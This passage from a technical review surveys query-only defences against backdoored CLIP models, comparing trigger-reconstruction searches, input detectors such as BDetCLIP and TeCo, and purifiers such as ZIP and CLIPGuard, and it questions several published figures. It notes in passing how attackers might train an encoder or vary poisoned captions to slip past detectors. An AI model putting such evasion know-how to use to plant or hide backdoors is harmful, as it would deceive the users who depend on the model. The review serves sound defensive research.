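A number of queries that is enough for tiny images therefore gives a much poorer estimate at CLIP's usual image size. A defender can reduce d by searching only for coarse patterns, such as large blocks of uniform colour, but might then miss a trigger with fine detail.

### B3D and AEVA

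Two methods from 2021 used estimated gradients to inspect classifiers. *Black-Box Detection of Backdoor Attacks With Limited Information and Data* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduced one of them, B3D, which reconstructs a possible trigger for each class. According to Guo and colleagues, B3D estimates gradients from the model's confidence scores, so it can't inspect a service that returns only the top label.

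Guo and colleagues designed AEVA for models that return only their top label. Most small changes to an image don't change that label, so they provide no information. AEVA first blends the image with one from the suspected target class until the model is close to changing its label. It then adds random patterns to the blended image, scores each pattern +1 if the model outputs the target class and −1 if it doesn't, and averages the patterns weighted by these scores. The result approximates the direction in which the target class becomes more likely.

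AEVA looks for a small change to each image that produces the target label, without reconstructing the mask and pattern separately. It then checks whether this change is concentrated in a few pixels. In a backdoored model, the change tends to concentrate where the trigger would be, creating a high peak.

One image is often not enough. In a test by Guo and colleagues, about 47% of the peaks for the attacker's class were no higher than those for harmless classes. If images are independent, the chance that none of six shows a distinctive peak is 0.47⁶, or about 1%.

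AEVA was tested on 240 backdoored and 240 clean models for each of three data sets. It correctly identified 91.7% to 96.7% of the backdoored models and 95.4% to 99.2% of the clean ones. Its performance was close to that of Neural Cleanse, which had access to the models' parameters. But the test images were only 32 or 64 pixels wide, and AEVA became unreliable with large triggers.

AEVA used 200 queries for each gradient estimate and 40 clean images per class. Its published algorithm tests every class as a possible target for images from every other class. With ten classes, that requires 10 × 9 × 40 = 3,600 separate searches, or 720,000 queries for one gradient estimate per search. With 200 classes, the same calculation gives 318 million queries, which would cost almost $32,000 at Google's price per image. The full total is higher because each search takes several steps and the blending also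 uses queries. AEVA also needs labels for its images, which neither DECREE nor CLIP-Inspector requires.

### Applying the idea to CLIP

*DeBackdoor* (2025) avoids gradients by using simulated annealing. The program makes a random change to a candidate trigger and keeps it if the trigger works better. It also accepts some changes that make the trigger worse, so that it doesn't get stuck with a mediocre one, but it does this less often as the search continues. In tests with eight attacks and five data sets, the paper reports better results than detectors with more access. The output includes the attacker's target label, so this method too searches for a class.

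A customer of an embedding service has more information than AEVA assumes, because embeddings from both encoders are enough to compute CLIP-Inspector's margin for any list of texts. If the customer used 9,800 queries for each of the 32 steps, 50 classes would require 15.7 million queries. These would cost about $1,570 and take 18 days at 600 requests a minute. The actual totals would probably be higher, since noisy gradients usually require more steps.

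For a one-time check of an important component, $1,570 might be acceptable. With 1,000 classes, the same check would cost about $31,000 and take a full year, by which time the provider might have replaced the model. DECREE's objective would need only one search regardless of the number of classes, and the customer could compute it from image embeddings alone. However, it would still favour small triggers, and estimated gradients might be too noisy to reach an average similarity of 0.99.

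Services also accept images only in ordinary file formats. These usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the customer can't change a value by less than one level, and compression may distort the changes the customer does make. AEVA's tests on small classifiers don't show whether a search would succeed under these conditions on a model the size of CLIP. The method of Feng and colleagues and CLIP-Inspector both use the model's parameters.

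## Experiments on screening inputs through queries

A user who can't search the model for a backdoor can instead put a detector in front of it that rejects suspicious images and lets the others through. The detector sends each image, or altered copies of it, to the model and compares the answers. It doesn't need the model's parameters, and the user never has to settle whether the model has a backdoor. (Some defences, including that of Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, try to remove the trigger rather than reject the image.)

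### Detectors made for supervised classifiers

Three older detectors alter the image and watch how the prediction changes. Their inventors designed them for supervised classifiers.

STRIP (2019) blends the incoming image with other images. The prediction for an ordinary image usually varies with the image added. A strong trigger keeps producing the attacker's class whichever image is added, so STRIP treats unusually steady predictions as suspicious.

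SCALE-UP (2023) multiplies an image's pixel values by several factors, which brightens the image and washes out detail. As this happens, the label tends to change for an ordinary image but stay the same for a triggered one.

TeCo (2023) applies several kinds of damage to the image, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, and increases the severity of each until the label changes. For an ordinary image, the label changes at a similar severity for every kind of damage. A trigger may still work in thick fog but fail after slight blurring, so a large spread in these severities suggests a trigger.

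SCALE-UP and TeCo need only the top label, so they could run even on a service that returns nothing else. STRIP normally uses class scores to measure how random the predictions are. The main drawback is the number of queries. When Niu and colleagues tried all three on CLIP, they used 64 overlays per image for STRIP and up to 72 altered copies per image for TeCo (12 kinds of damage at up to six severities).

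### How BDetCLIP scores an image

*Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2025), published at the machine-learning conference ICML, introduces BDetCLIP, which changes the class texts while keeping the image fixed. A photograph of a goldfish matches many details in a description of goldfish, whereas a trigger is usually a meaningless pattern that training has linked to a class. When the texts change, a triggered image's similarity to them should therefore change less than a clean image's.

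The user first asks a language model for two kinds of text about every class:

- Related texts are several sentences about the class's features, such as a goldfish's colour, shape, fins and way of swimming.
- The unrelated text starts with "A photo of a goldfish" and continues with a short random sentence, for instance about sunlight in a city street.

The text encoder turns these texts into embeddings. For class j, let bⱼ be the average embedding of the related texts, scaled to length one, and rⱼ the embedding of the unrelated text. An image with the unit-length embedding u gets the score

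score(u) = Σⱼ (u · bⱼ − u · rⱼ)

The sum runs over all classes because the image's true class is unknown. The detector flags the image if the score is below a threshold ε.

Since u appears in every term, the score equals u · w, where w = Σⱼ (bⱼ − rⱼ). The user can compute w once and then needs only one dot product per image. An application that already requests each image's embedding doesn't have to send any additional images.

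The short form also shows that BDetCLIP measures the embedding only along w, so a trigger that moves the embedding at right angles to w doesn't change the score. An attacker who trains the encoder and can guess the class list could compute a similar w and teach the encoder to give triggered images ordinary scores. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that sophisticated attackers might use their findings to evade the detector, and they leave tests of this to future work.

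BDetCLIP needs embeddings from both encoders, so it could run on the embedding services of Google and Amazon. It can't run on a service that returns only image embeddings, only scores for a fixed list of classes, or only the top label. It also needs a class list, which users of open-ended image search don't have, though they could perhaps borrow ImageNet's. The attacker's target is only one of many classes in the sum, so the method might work even if the target is missing from the list, but Niu and colleagues tested only targets that were on it.

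GPT-4 wrote the texts for a data set with 101 kinds of food in about 17 minutes for $2.50. Two small open models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, took longer, but their texts worked about as well.

### The test on ImageNet

For their main test, Niu and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP on 500,000 image-caption pairs, 1,500 of which had a trigger in the image and a caption naming the target class. They put the trigger on 15,000 of 50,000 ImageNet test images. The trigger was either a small patch or a faint overlay, depending on the attack. In the "label-consistent" version of each attack, the poisoned training images already showed the target class, so their captions looked correct.

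The preprint gives these AUROC values for the target "ant":

| Detector | Patch | Overlay | Patch, label-consistent | Overlay, label-consistent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.597 | 0.215 | 0.656 | 0.216 | 0.421 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.740 | 0.670 | 0.715 | 0.737 | 0.716 |
| TeCo | 0.934 | 0.974 | 0.889 | 0.981 | 0.945 |
| BDetCLIP | 0.990 | 0.943 | 0.979 | 0.942 | 0.964 |

BDetCLIP's lead over TeCo is small here and comes entirely from the patches, since TeCo did better on both overlays. The gap was wider for other targets. BDetCLIP averaged 0.946 against TeCo's 0.890 for "banana", and 0.975 against 0.881 for "basketball". BDetCLIP was also much faster, taking about three minutes for the 50,000 images, compared with nine for SCALE-UP, more than four hours for STRIP and more than ten for TeCo.

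STRIP's AUROCs for the overlays are well below 0.5, so it ranked most triggered images as less suspicious than clean ones. Laying another picture over a faint trigger probably weakens it, so the predictions vary more instead of less. On a CLIP model that Niu and colleagues trained from scratch, STRIP's AUROC for the overlay was 0.005. Reversing the ranking would have given a nearly perfect detector, but a user who doesn't know the trigger can't know when to reverse it. Flagging both extremes might help, but it would also cause more false alarms.

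In the test, 30% of the images were triggered, a far higher share than most products would receive. This share has little effect on the AUROC. BDetCLIP's average AUROC for "ant" was still 0.963 with 50% or 70% of the images triggered. But the share strongly affects what fraction of a detector's alarms are real.

The choice of texts can matter more than the choice between BDetCLIP and TeCo. When Niu and colleagues raised the limit on the unrelated sentences from 10 words to 30, the average AUROC dropped from 0.950 to 0.862, and the AUROC for the overlay dropped from 0.887 to 0.644. A user without the trigger can't measure these differences on the suspect model, but could keep the published settings or, as with repairs, compare settings on a model with a known backdoor.

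### Attacks that are harder to detect

Against BadCLIP, an attack by Liang and colleagues that survives much retraining, BDetCLIP's AUROC was only 0.694, compared with 0.794 for STRIP, 0.669 for SCALE-UP and 0.443 for TeCo. Liang and colleagues chose the trigger to match the target in the embedding space, which may make triggered images respond to texts more like real pictures of the target do. STRIP may do better because it tests how the prediction responds to changes in the image.

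BDetCLIP's AUROC rose to 0.909 after Niu and colleagues retrained the model with CleanCLIP, although the attack still succeeded 90.2% of the time. Retraining apparently made the triggered images easier to detect without making them much less effective. Niu and colleagues call the combination the most powerful defence against BadCLIP at the time. But retraining requires access to the model's parameters, so it can't help the users of remote services for whom they designed BDetCLIP.

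The evidence is mixed for backdoors in prompt-tuned models. *CLIP-Inspector* argues that no existing method would detect them, partly because the trigger hardly affects the image embedding. However, Niu and colleagues had already tested a modified BDetCLIP against the other attack called BadCLIP, which works through prompt learning, and reported an AUROC of 0.977, compared with 0.987 for STRIP and 0.976 for SCALE-UP. These results cover only one target on one data set, but they contradict that claim. The modified BDetCLIP also used the model's learned prompt, which a remote service may not let its customers combine with their own texts.

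Newer attacks may be harder still, since *BadCLIP++* reports that detectors including BDetCLIP did little better than chance against its own.

### Newer input detectors

*Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP* (2026) introduces Subspace Detection, which also varies the texts. While BDetCLIP uses texts about every class, Subspace Detection starts with the caption the model predicts for the image and collects other texts with the same meaning. The embeddings of these texts define a low-dimensional region of the embedding space. A real picture of a banana should be close to many ways of describing a banana, while a triggered picture should be close mainly to the caption the attacker used. The detector therefore flags images far from the region.

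Results from Niu and colleagues partly support this idea. When they replaced the standard class texts with detailed descriptions, one attack's success rate fell from 97.4% to 0.4%, but in most of the other cases they listed it stayed between 75% and 96%. A triggered image can be closer to the descriptions of the target class than to those of any other class, even if a real picture of the target class would be closer still.

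An attacker might avoid detection by using varied captions like those of Carlini and Terzis, which would link the trigger to many descriptions of the target. The poisoned captions of Niu and colleagues, by contrast, all followed the class template. The paper on Subspace Detection reports large improvements over earlier detectors against recent attacks. Like BDetCLIP, Subspace Detection needs embeddings from both encoders.

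Other detectors examine only the image encoder. *DeDe* (2024) is for people who download an encoder and know nothing about its training. It trains a decoder network to rebuild images from their embeddings. If a trigger has moved an image's embedding to that of a truck, the rebuilt image should look more like a truck than like the original. The user needs images to train the decoder on, but no texts or class list. In principle, image embeddings from a remote service would be enough, though the user would have to pay for embeddings of all the images used to train the decoder.

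*BackdoorIDS* (2026) detects triggers through "Attention Hijacking and Restoration", in which a trigger first dominates the encoder's attention and then stops dominating it. The paper reports high detection rates with few false alarms, and says the method works with both CLIP and the chatbot model LLaVA-1.5. It also found that noise and JPEG compression did little harm, which is useful for a service that receives compressed photographs.

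### Why the threshold needs clean images

All of these detectors need a threshold. In an appendix, Niu and colleagues set BDetCLIP's threshold to the lowest score among a small set of clean images, so the detector flags any incoming image that scores lower. They took this approach from earlier work, including SCALE-UP and TeCo.

The expected false-alarm rate follows from the number of clean images, n. Add one new clean image to the set, making n + 1 in total. If the new image is comparable to the others, each of the n + 1 images is equally likely to have the lowest score. The new one triggers a false alarm only if its score is the lowest, so

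expected false-alarm rate = 1 / (n + 1)

This is 1/51, or about 2%, with 50 images and about 0.2% with 500. The formula doesn't depend on the model or on how the scores are distributed, apart from ties.

The formula gives an average over many possible sets, and the rate for a particular set can be higher. The chance that the true rate exceeds r is (1 − r)ⁿ. With 50 images, the chance that more than 5% of clean images raise an alarm is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. With 500 images, the chance that the rate exceeds 1% is less than 1%.

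A larger set doesn't improve the detector, though. It tends to lower the threshold, which reduces false alarms but also lets more triggered images through. How many depends on how well the detector separates the two groups. If the scores of clean and triggered images both follow normal distributions with the same spread, then

detection rate = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − Φ⁻¹(1 − f))

where f is the false-alarm rate, Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The table applies this formula to four of BDetCLIP's results. Real scores won't follow it exactly.

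| Result | AUROC | Detected with 2% false alarms | Detected with 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, target "ant" | 0.990 | 89% | 58% |
| Average for "ant" | 0.964 | 69% | 29% |
| BadCLIP after CleanCLIP | 0.909 | 43% | 11% |
| BadCLIP | 0.694 | 9% | 1% |

At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the detector would miss almost a third of the triggered images despite its AUROC of 0.964. Against BadCLIP, it would miss nine out of ten.

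### How many alarms are real

Suppose a detector catches 95% of triggered images and has a false-alarm rate of 2%. Under the same assumption about the scores, this would take an AUROC of about 0.996, better than BDetCLIP's average for any of the ImageNet targets. Suppose also that one image in 10,000 carries a trigger. Among a million images, 100 have a trigger, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 2% of the 999,900 clean images, which is 19,998 false alarms. The share of real alarms is

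95 / (95 + 19,998) = 0.47%

or about 1 in 211. If 30% of the images had a trigger, as in the test by Niu and colleagues, 95% of the alarms would be real. The detector is the same in both cases.

Whether 20,000 false alarms per million images are acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. An online shop could ask the customer to type a query instead of searching by image. A content filter could send flagged images to human moderators, but at ten seconds each, 20,000 images would take almost 56 hours to review. Automatically rejecting 2% of legitimate medical images would probably be unacceptable.

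A user can make the alarms more informative by counting them per account. If false alarms are independent, a customer who uploads 20 clean images has about a 0.7% chance of causing three or more. An attacker who uploads 20 triggered images would cause far more alarms. However, someone who keeps photographing the same unusual object will also cause repeated alarms. An attacker can also spread the images over several accounts, or may need only one image to get through.

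### Where the clean images can come from

Most teams can easily find fifty clean images. They can take their own photographs or use pictures from before an attacker had any reason to target the product. These images would be unsafe only if an attacker had planted the trigger in them.

It is harder to find images that resemble what the product will receive. The 1/(n + 1) formula assumes that the clean set is comparable to the incoming clean images, but 50 photographs taken in an office may not resemble customers' uploads. If 10% of uploads are screenshots, and all of them score lower than the office photographs, the false-alarm rate will be at least 10%, however many office photographs the team adds. BDetCLIP may be especially prone to this because it flags images that match the class descriptions poorly, and a harmless picture of something outside the class list may also match them poorly.

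A team can solve this by sampling real uploads, but it can't be sure that they are clean. If one upload in 10,000 has a trigger, a random sample of 50 has a 0.5% chance of containing at least one, and a sample of 500 has a 5% chance. BDetCLIP's threshold depends on a single image, so one triggered image with a very low score would lower the threshold so far that most other triggered images would pass.

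Using the kth-lowest score as the threshold is safer. By the same reasoning, the expected false-alarm rate is k/(n + 1). With 500 images and k = 5, this is about 1%, and one or two triggered images in the sample would have little effect on the threshold. To keep an attacker from filling the sample, the team should also limit how many images it takes from any one account and inspect the lowest-scoring images. A person would notice a patch that appears in several unrelated pictures, but might miss a faint overlay.

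The team also has to repeat this work when the uploads change or the provider replaces the model. The queries cost almost nothing, so most of the effort goes into choosing and checking the images. A lack of clean data for setting a threshold is therefore an obstacle mainly for products that have no users yet or whose operators aren't allowed to keep or inspect the images.

### Comparing two encoders

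A user can also check a suspect model against a public CLIP model from another source. The user sends an image to the suspect model, runs the public model on it with the same list of classes, and compares the labels, since embeddings from different models aren't directly comparable. If one model labels the image a stop sign and the other labels it a cat, something may be wrong. This check needs only the top label from the suspect model, so it is one of the few options for a customer who can't see inside the product. Niu and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison.

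Disagreement between models without backdoors would cause many false alarms. OpenAI's best original CLIP model has 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet and the smaller ResNet-50 version has about 60%, so they must disagree on at least 16% of the images even if neither has a backdoor. To reduce false alarms, the user could flag an image only if the suspect model's label is missing from the second model's ten best guesses. But this would miss an attack that turns one kind of traffic sign into another, because the second model would probably rank both signs highly. The user would also need clean images to choose the cut-off and measure the false-alarm rate.

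A user with a trustworthy second encoder is often better off using it instead of the suspect one. If the second encoder is accurate enough for the task, replacing the first takes less compute than running both and removes the need for a threshold.

Comparing the suspect encoder with a second model makes sense if the second model can't replace it. The suspect encoder may be part of a sealed device, or a chatbot's other components may depend on its embeddings. The second model may also be too inaccurate to use alone but accurate enough to distinguish a cat from a stop sign.

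The second encoder doesn't have to be trustworthy, as long as it doesn't have the same backdoor. An attacker who has poisoned one supplier's model would have to make the other model respond to the same trigger with the same wrong label. Two models trained on the same web data might share a backdoor without being attacked separately. The birthday cake that Huang and colleagues investigated is a possible example. A user should therefore choose a second encoder with different training data, although the difference is hard to confirm when the supplier hasn't released the data.

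## Experiments on removing triggers from inputs through queries

Purification alters an incoming image so that any trigger in it stops working while the content stays recognisable. The altered image then goes to the model, so the user still gets an answer, whereas a detector would reject a suspicious image. This makes purification suitable for products that can't refuse an image, such as a tool that sorts medical scans. But clean images usually go through the same process, which can damage them.

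Researchers often report poisoned accuracy (PA), the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class after purification, because attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy (CA) don't fully measure how well purification works. If a purifier blurs a triggered picture of a cat so much that the model labels it a boat, the attacker who wanted "truck" has failed, but the label is still wrong.

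### Blurring and restoring

Blurring can destroy a trigger made of fine detail, but it also removes detail the model needs. ZIP, which Shi, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification*, blurs the image and then restores it with a diffusion model. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step until a picture resembling its training data appears. Triggers are unlikely to occur in that data, so the diffusion model should restore the image's content but not the trigger.

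Let A be the operation that replaces each block of pixels with its average, and A† the operation that enlarges the result to the original size. Any image x then splits into two parts:

x = A†Ax + (I − A†A)x

where I leaves the image unchanged. The part A†Ax survives the blur, and the rest is the fine detail that the blur removes. ZIP takes the surviving part from the incoming image and lets the generator supply the detail. If the incoming image is a clean image x plus a trigger p, the output is

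purified image = x + A†Ap + δ

where δ is an error confined to the fine detail. The output therefore still contains a blurred version of the trigger, A†Ap. With blocks of 2 × 2 pixels, a checkerboard of single black and white pixels turns into uniform grey, while a plain red square that lines up with the blocks doesn't change at all. ZIP loosens its hold on the incoming image in the later steps of generation, which may weaken what is left.

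Shi and colleagues tested ZIP on supervised classifiers. On Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, it reduced a patch's ASR from 94.53% to 7.55% and a faint overlay's from 99.85% to 8.35%. PA was 83.97% for the patch and 78.36% for the overlay. But these results come from blocks of 2 × 2 pixels for the patch and 4 × 4 for the overlay, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger has to choose one size. With 2 × 2 blocks, the overlay still worked on 26.11% of images. Blocks of 4 × 4 would have been a good choice for both triggers, but blocks of 8 × 8 cut CA to about 72%.

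ZIP needs no output from the suspect model, so it adds no queries and could protect a product that returns only the top label.

### Weak noise everywhere, strong noise in places

A defender can add random noise to the image instead of blurring it, then remove the noise with a diffusion model. In *SampDetox*, Yang, Jia and colleagues (2024) first studied how much noise was needed to stop ten attacks on small images. Weak noise was enough for triggers that barely changed the image's appearance. The triggers that survived weak noise were all fairly conspicuous, which should make them easier to locate.

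SampDetox uses this finding in two stages. It adds noise according to

noisy image = √ᾱ × image + √(1 − ᾱ) × z

where z is random noise and ᾱ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the number of noise steps grows. Yang and colleagues recommend 20 steps for the whole image. With a common schedule of 1,000 steps, this gives the noise a weight of only about 0.08. The diffusion model then cleans the image, and SampDetox compares the result with the original pixel by pixel. Where they differ most, it suspects a conspicuous trigger. It adds up to 120 steps of noise there, a weight of about 0.38, and cleans the image again.

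On CIFAR-10, a set of images 32 pixels wide, SampDetox reduced the ASR of a patch from 99.97% to 2.11%. It was less successful against SIG, an attack that lays wavy stripes over the whole image. The ASR fell from 98.50% to 11.03%, and PA was only 65.06%. Against the less visible triggers, doubling the first stage to 40 steps, which adds more noise, left the ASR at about 1.7% but lowered CA from 90.65% to 82.30%.

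Like ZIP, SampDetox relies on a pretrained generator rather than the suspect model's output, and it assumes that the generator has never learned the trigger. This is probably true for a patch of random colours, but it may not be for the birthday cake that Huang and colleagues found in CLIP's training data. A generator trained on web pictures has learned what a birthday cake looks like and might restore it faithfully.

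### Larger patches and larger images

Whether purification works can depend on the size of the patch. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) tested ZIP on CIFAR-10 with a 2 × 2 pixel patch and measured an ASR of 0.90%. *Lite-BD* (Miah and Bi, 2026) used a 6 × 6 patch on the same data set, and the ASR stayed at 100% with ZIP and 98.8% with SampDetox. Miah and Bi suggest that the diffusion models reconstructed the patch. This fits the formula for ZIP's output, because more of a large patch survives a blur.

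Image size matters too. Against an overlay trigger, SampDetox left an ASR of 1.96% on CIFAR-10 in tests by Yang and colleagues, but 97.71% on Imagenette images 256 pixels wide in tests by Yu and colleagues. The recommended noise levels may be too weak for larger images, which would be a problem for CLIP because its input images are usually 224 pixels wide.

Miah and Bi's own method, Lite-BD, shrinks the image by a random factor and enlarges it again with a super-resolution network, which fills in plausible detail. It then compares the model's labels for the original and altered images. If the label has changed, Lite-BD uses the altered image. If not, it removes one band of spatial frequencies at a time, from coarse patterns to fine ones, and checks the label after each removal. If the label never changes, it treats the image as clean and returns the original.

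Lite-BD requires only the model's top label. It reduced the attack success rate of the 6 × 6 patch to 2.4% on CIFAR-10, but on a set of traffic signs a patch still worked 54.4% of the time, compared with 24.2% for SampDetox. Its decision rule also replaces the correct label of a clean image with a wrong one whenever shrinking or filtering changes that label. Average accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 93.3% to 88.2%. Miah and Bi tested supervised classifiers, not CLIP.

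*BDFirewall* (2025) adapts purification to how visible the trigger is. According to Yu and colleagues, the method needs some clean images to set its thresholds.

### Purification tested on CLIP

Yu and colleagues tested purification methods on CLIP, including their own, SemPurify. SemPurify first passes the incoming image through a separate image-tagging model, which returns an embedding and a list of tags such as "church" and "sky". It then blurs the image and has a text-to-image generator restore it, guided by the tags, the embedding and the blurred picture. In their example, a patch that made a classifier label a church as a dog caused the tagging model to add two tags, neither related to dogs.

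The attack was the prompt-learning version of BadCLIP, which uses a faint pattern as its trigger. The table gives the results on Caltech101, a set of images of 101 kinds of object, and OxfordPets, a set of images of cat and dog breeds. ShrinkPad, the simplest method, shrinks the image and pads the border. BDMAE queries the model to find a suspicious region, masks it and repaints it with a neural network.

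| Defence | Caltech101 CA | Caltech101 ASR | Caltech101 PA | OxfordPets CA | OxfordPets ASR | OxfordPets PA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 98.3% | 2.6% | 96.0% | 99.3% | 5.5% |
| ShrinkPad | 91.7% | 0.9% | 91.0% | 93.4% | 47.9% | 51.3% |
| BDMAE | 86.2% | 35.6% | 58.0% | 86.8% | 49.3% | 49.0% |
| ZIP | 90.7% | 1.1% | 90.7% | 90.2% | 5.7% | 90.4% |
| SampDetox | 90.6% | 0.3% | 91.2% | 89.3% | 4.1% | 92.1% |
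| SemPurify | 91.3% | 0.2% | 91.3% | 93.4% | 3.2% | 93.3% |

All three methods that use a diffusion model worked well and performed similarly. On Caltech101, ShrinkPad did almost as well in about five milliseconds per image. However, a faint pattern is probably the easiest kind of trigger to remove. Yu and colleagues didn't test a patch trigger on CLIP. They also didn't test the other BadCLIP attack, by Liang and colleagues, whose patch still works after much retraining.

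Some of SemPurify's numbers are also uncertain. For one attack on Imagenette that slightly warps the image, the PA is 82.34% in the main results but 76.91% in a later comparison that appears to use the same set-up.

SemPurify needs nothing from the suspect model, but it needs a trustworthy tagging model. It uses RAM, which relies on text embeddings from a pretrained CLIP encoder, so the user has to trust that second CLIP model.

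### How CLIPGuard finds and repaints a trigger

CLIPGuard, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's method, tries to find the part of the image that causes the wrong answer and repaints only that part.

**Stage 1: find sensitive areas.** CLIPGuard requests the embedding e₀ of the whole image. It then divides the image into a grid, masks one cell at a time and requests the embedding eᵢ of each masked version. The shift for cell i is the distance

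Δᵢ = ‖eᵢ − e₀‖

If embeddings have unit length and removing a cell lowers the cosine similarity with the original to 0.8, the shift is √(2 − 2 × 0.8), or about 0.63. Cells with a shift above a threshold τ_H go on to the next stage.

In the second stage, a large segmentation model called SAM (Segment Anything Model) outlines the objects and patches in the sensitive cells. According to Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, restricting SAM to these cells reduces the computation for segmentation by 60% to 90%. CLIPGuard also requests an embedding of each isolated segment.

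**Stage 3: score each segment.** CLIPGuard repaints segment s, which gives a new image x̂ₛ, and computes

Δeₛ = ‖f(x̂ₛ) − e₀‖

ΔSimₛ = (1/k) Σₜ [Sim(x, t) − Sim(x̂ₛ, t)]

Score(s) = α × Δeₛ + β × ΔSimₛ

Here f is the image encoder, Sim is the cosine similarity, and t runs over the k texts that best match the original image. If the score exceeds a second threshold, τₛ, CLIPGuard treats the segment as a trigger.

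In **stage 4**, CLIPGuard repaints the suspicious segments. For high-resolution images, it uses the image generator Stable Diffusion, prompted to generate a realistic background. For small images, it uses a 2004 algorithm that fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. CLIPGuard also stores the embeddings of the triggers it finds, so that it can recognise them in later images without repeating all the work.

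A segment can score high without being a trigger. Removing the dog from a clean photograph of a dog also shifts the embedding and lowers the similarity to "a photo of a dog". The method relies on triggers having a larger effect than ordinary objects, and the threshold has to fall between the two. If the threshold is too low, CLIPGuard paints over the object the model should recognise. If a harmless object such as a common logo then enters the store of known triggers, it might cause errors in many later images.

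The two parts of the score also have very different scales. Suppose that repainting a trigger lowers the cosine similarity with the original image to 0.8 and the similarity to the attacker's text from 0.35 to 0.20, while the similarities to the other four of the top five texts stay the same. Then Δe is 0.63 and ΔSim is only 0.03, so the texts hardly affect the decision unless β is much larger than α. The paper gives no values for α, β, k or either threshold, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to look for them in the published code.

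### Reported results

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy planted backdoors in a CLIP model with a ViT-B/16 encoder by fine-tuning it on data with triggers in 10% of the samples. They tested it on STL-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and on a subset of ImageNet. The four traditional attacks used a patch, an overlay, a printed object and a label-consistent trigger. The table shows the averages.

| Test set | ASR without defence | ASR with CLIPGuard | CA without defence | CA with CLIPGuard |
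|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 98.41% | 3.22% | 90.04% | 83.95% |
| ImageNet subset | 98.07% | 4.18% | 58.26% | 54.69% |

The ASR was similarly low, between 2% and 5%, for three newer attacks, including Liang and colleagues' BadCLIP. Another, SCAM, writes misleading words in the image. It isn't a backdoor because it needs no poisoned training, but a method that paints over suspicious regions can plausibly remove the words.

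Clean accuracy (CA) fell by about six percentage points on STL-10. A user who processes mostly clean images would get roughly one more wrong answer for every 16 images, whether or not the model had a backdoor. The abstract's ASR "as low as 1.05%" and CA "up to 86.34%" come from tests of different attacks. CA was 82.03% in the test with an ASR of 1.05%.

The paper doesn't report PA, so it isn't clear how often the model recognised the true content after repainting. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy say they used both zero-shot classification and a linear probe, but their tables don't show which one the figures come from.

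The share of poisoned data was also high. In a separate test with shares from 5% to 20%, the attack success rate under CLIPGuard stayed between 3.15% and 5.07%. Carlini and Terzis implanted a backdoor by poisoning only 0.01% of the data. A weaker backdoor may shift the embedding less and so be harder to locate.

### Numbers that don't fit

The model's accuracy without a defense, about 58% on the ImageNet subset, is puzzlingly low. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy describe the subset as Imagenette, whose creator chose ten classes that are easy to tell apart. Yu and colleagues report 86.7% on Imagenette for an ordinary ResNet-34 classifier. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder scored 66.8% on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and choosing among ten should be far easier. Careless fine-tuning could have damaged the model, although accuracy on STL-10 was about 90% after the same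 procedure.

Alternatively, some of the figures may come from the full ImageNet benchmark, on which the smaller ResNet-50 version of CLIP scores about 60%. For the printed-object attack, the paper lists a CA of 53.00% and an ASR of 42.40% after the repair method PAR, and an ASR of 62.30% after CleanCLIP. Singh and colleagues had already published the same three values for a striped patch on a ResNet-50 encoder. The paper doesn't explain the match, which may be a coincidence. If the values come from that experiment, the comparison mixes different triggers, encoders and test sets.

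The number of classes affects how to read CLIPGuard's results. With a CA of 54.69%, the model misclassifies 45.31% of clean images. If there are ten classes and these errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, about 5% of images from other classes would be assigned to the target class even without a trigger. An ASR of 4.18% would then mean that CLIPGuard had removed the triggers' effect completely. With 1,000 classes, such errors would account for only about 0.05%, and nearly all of the 4.18% would come from triggers that still worked.

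The paper also gives two different clean accuracies for CLIPGuard against the printed-object attack on the ImageNet subset, 52.37% in one table and 58.37% in another, with the same ASR of 4.56%. A single mistyped digit could explain this. If 58.37% is right, the average CA under the four attacks rises from 54.69% to 56.19%, but the model would also be slightly more accurate on clean images with CLIPGuard than without a defence (57.60%).

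The results for the rival methods contain further coincidences. Against BadCLIP, PAR has an ASR of 30.40% on both STL-10 and the ImageNet subset, and CleanerCLIP, another retraining method, has 19.87% on both. None of this shows that CLIPGuard doesn't work, but somebody should rerun the published code before a user relies on the figures, especially the comparisons.

### Whether it is fully black-box

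CLIPGuard does run without the model's parameters or gradients, but the text similarities in its score amount to logits.

The threshold τ_H depends on the data set, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy don't explain how a user should set it. Setting it the way one sets a detector's threshold would require clean images, which CLIPGuard supposedly doesn't need. If the researchers chose it by looking at the ASR, they used triggered images, which a real defender doesn't have.

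CLIPGuard also adds two third-party models, SAM and Stable Diffusion, which could themselves be tampered with. A tampered SAM could fail to outline a particular patch, and a tampered Stable Diffusion could add one to the image. An attacker would have to compromise the right combination of models, so the risk is probably small for files from well-known publishers. But early versions of Stable Diffusion encode prompts with a CLIP text encoder, so the system's owner may have to trust a second CLIP model.

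The choice of baselines makes it hard to judge CLIPGuard as a black-box method. CleanCLIP, CleanerCLIP, PAR and ABD all change the model or read its internals. In their abstract, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy call CleanCLIP and CleanerCLIP "existing black-box defenses", though they list both as white-box in their survey of earlier work. They also discuss BDetCLIP and ZIP, which a user without the parameters could use instead, but they tested neither. CLIPGuard also didn't always have the lowest ASR among the methods they tested. Against the overlay on the ImageNet subset, ASR was 2.13% with PAR and 5.92% with CLIPGuard.

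### Triggers that cover the whole image

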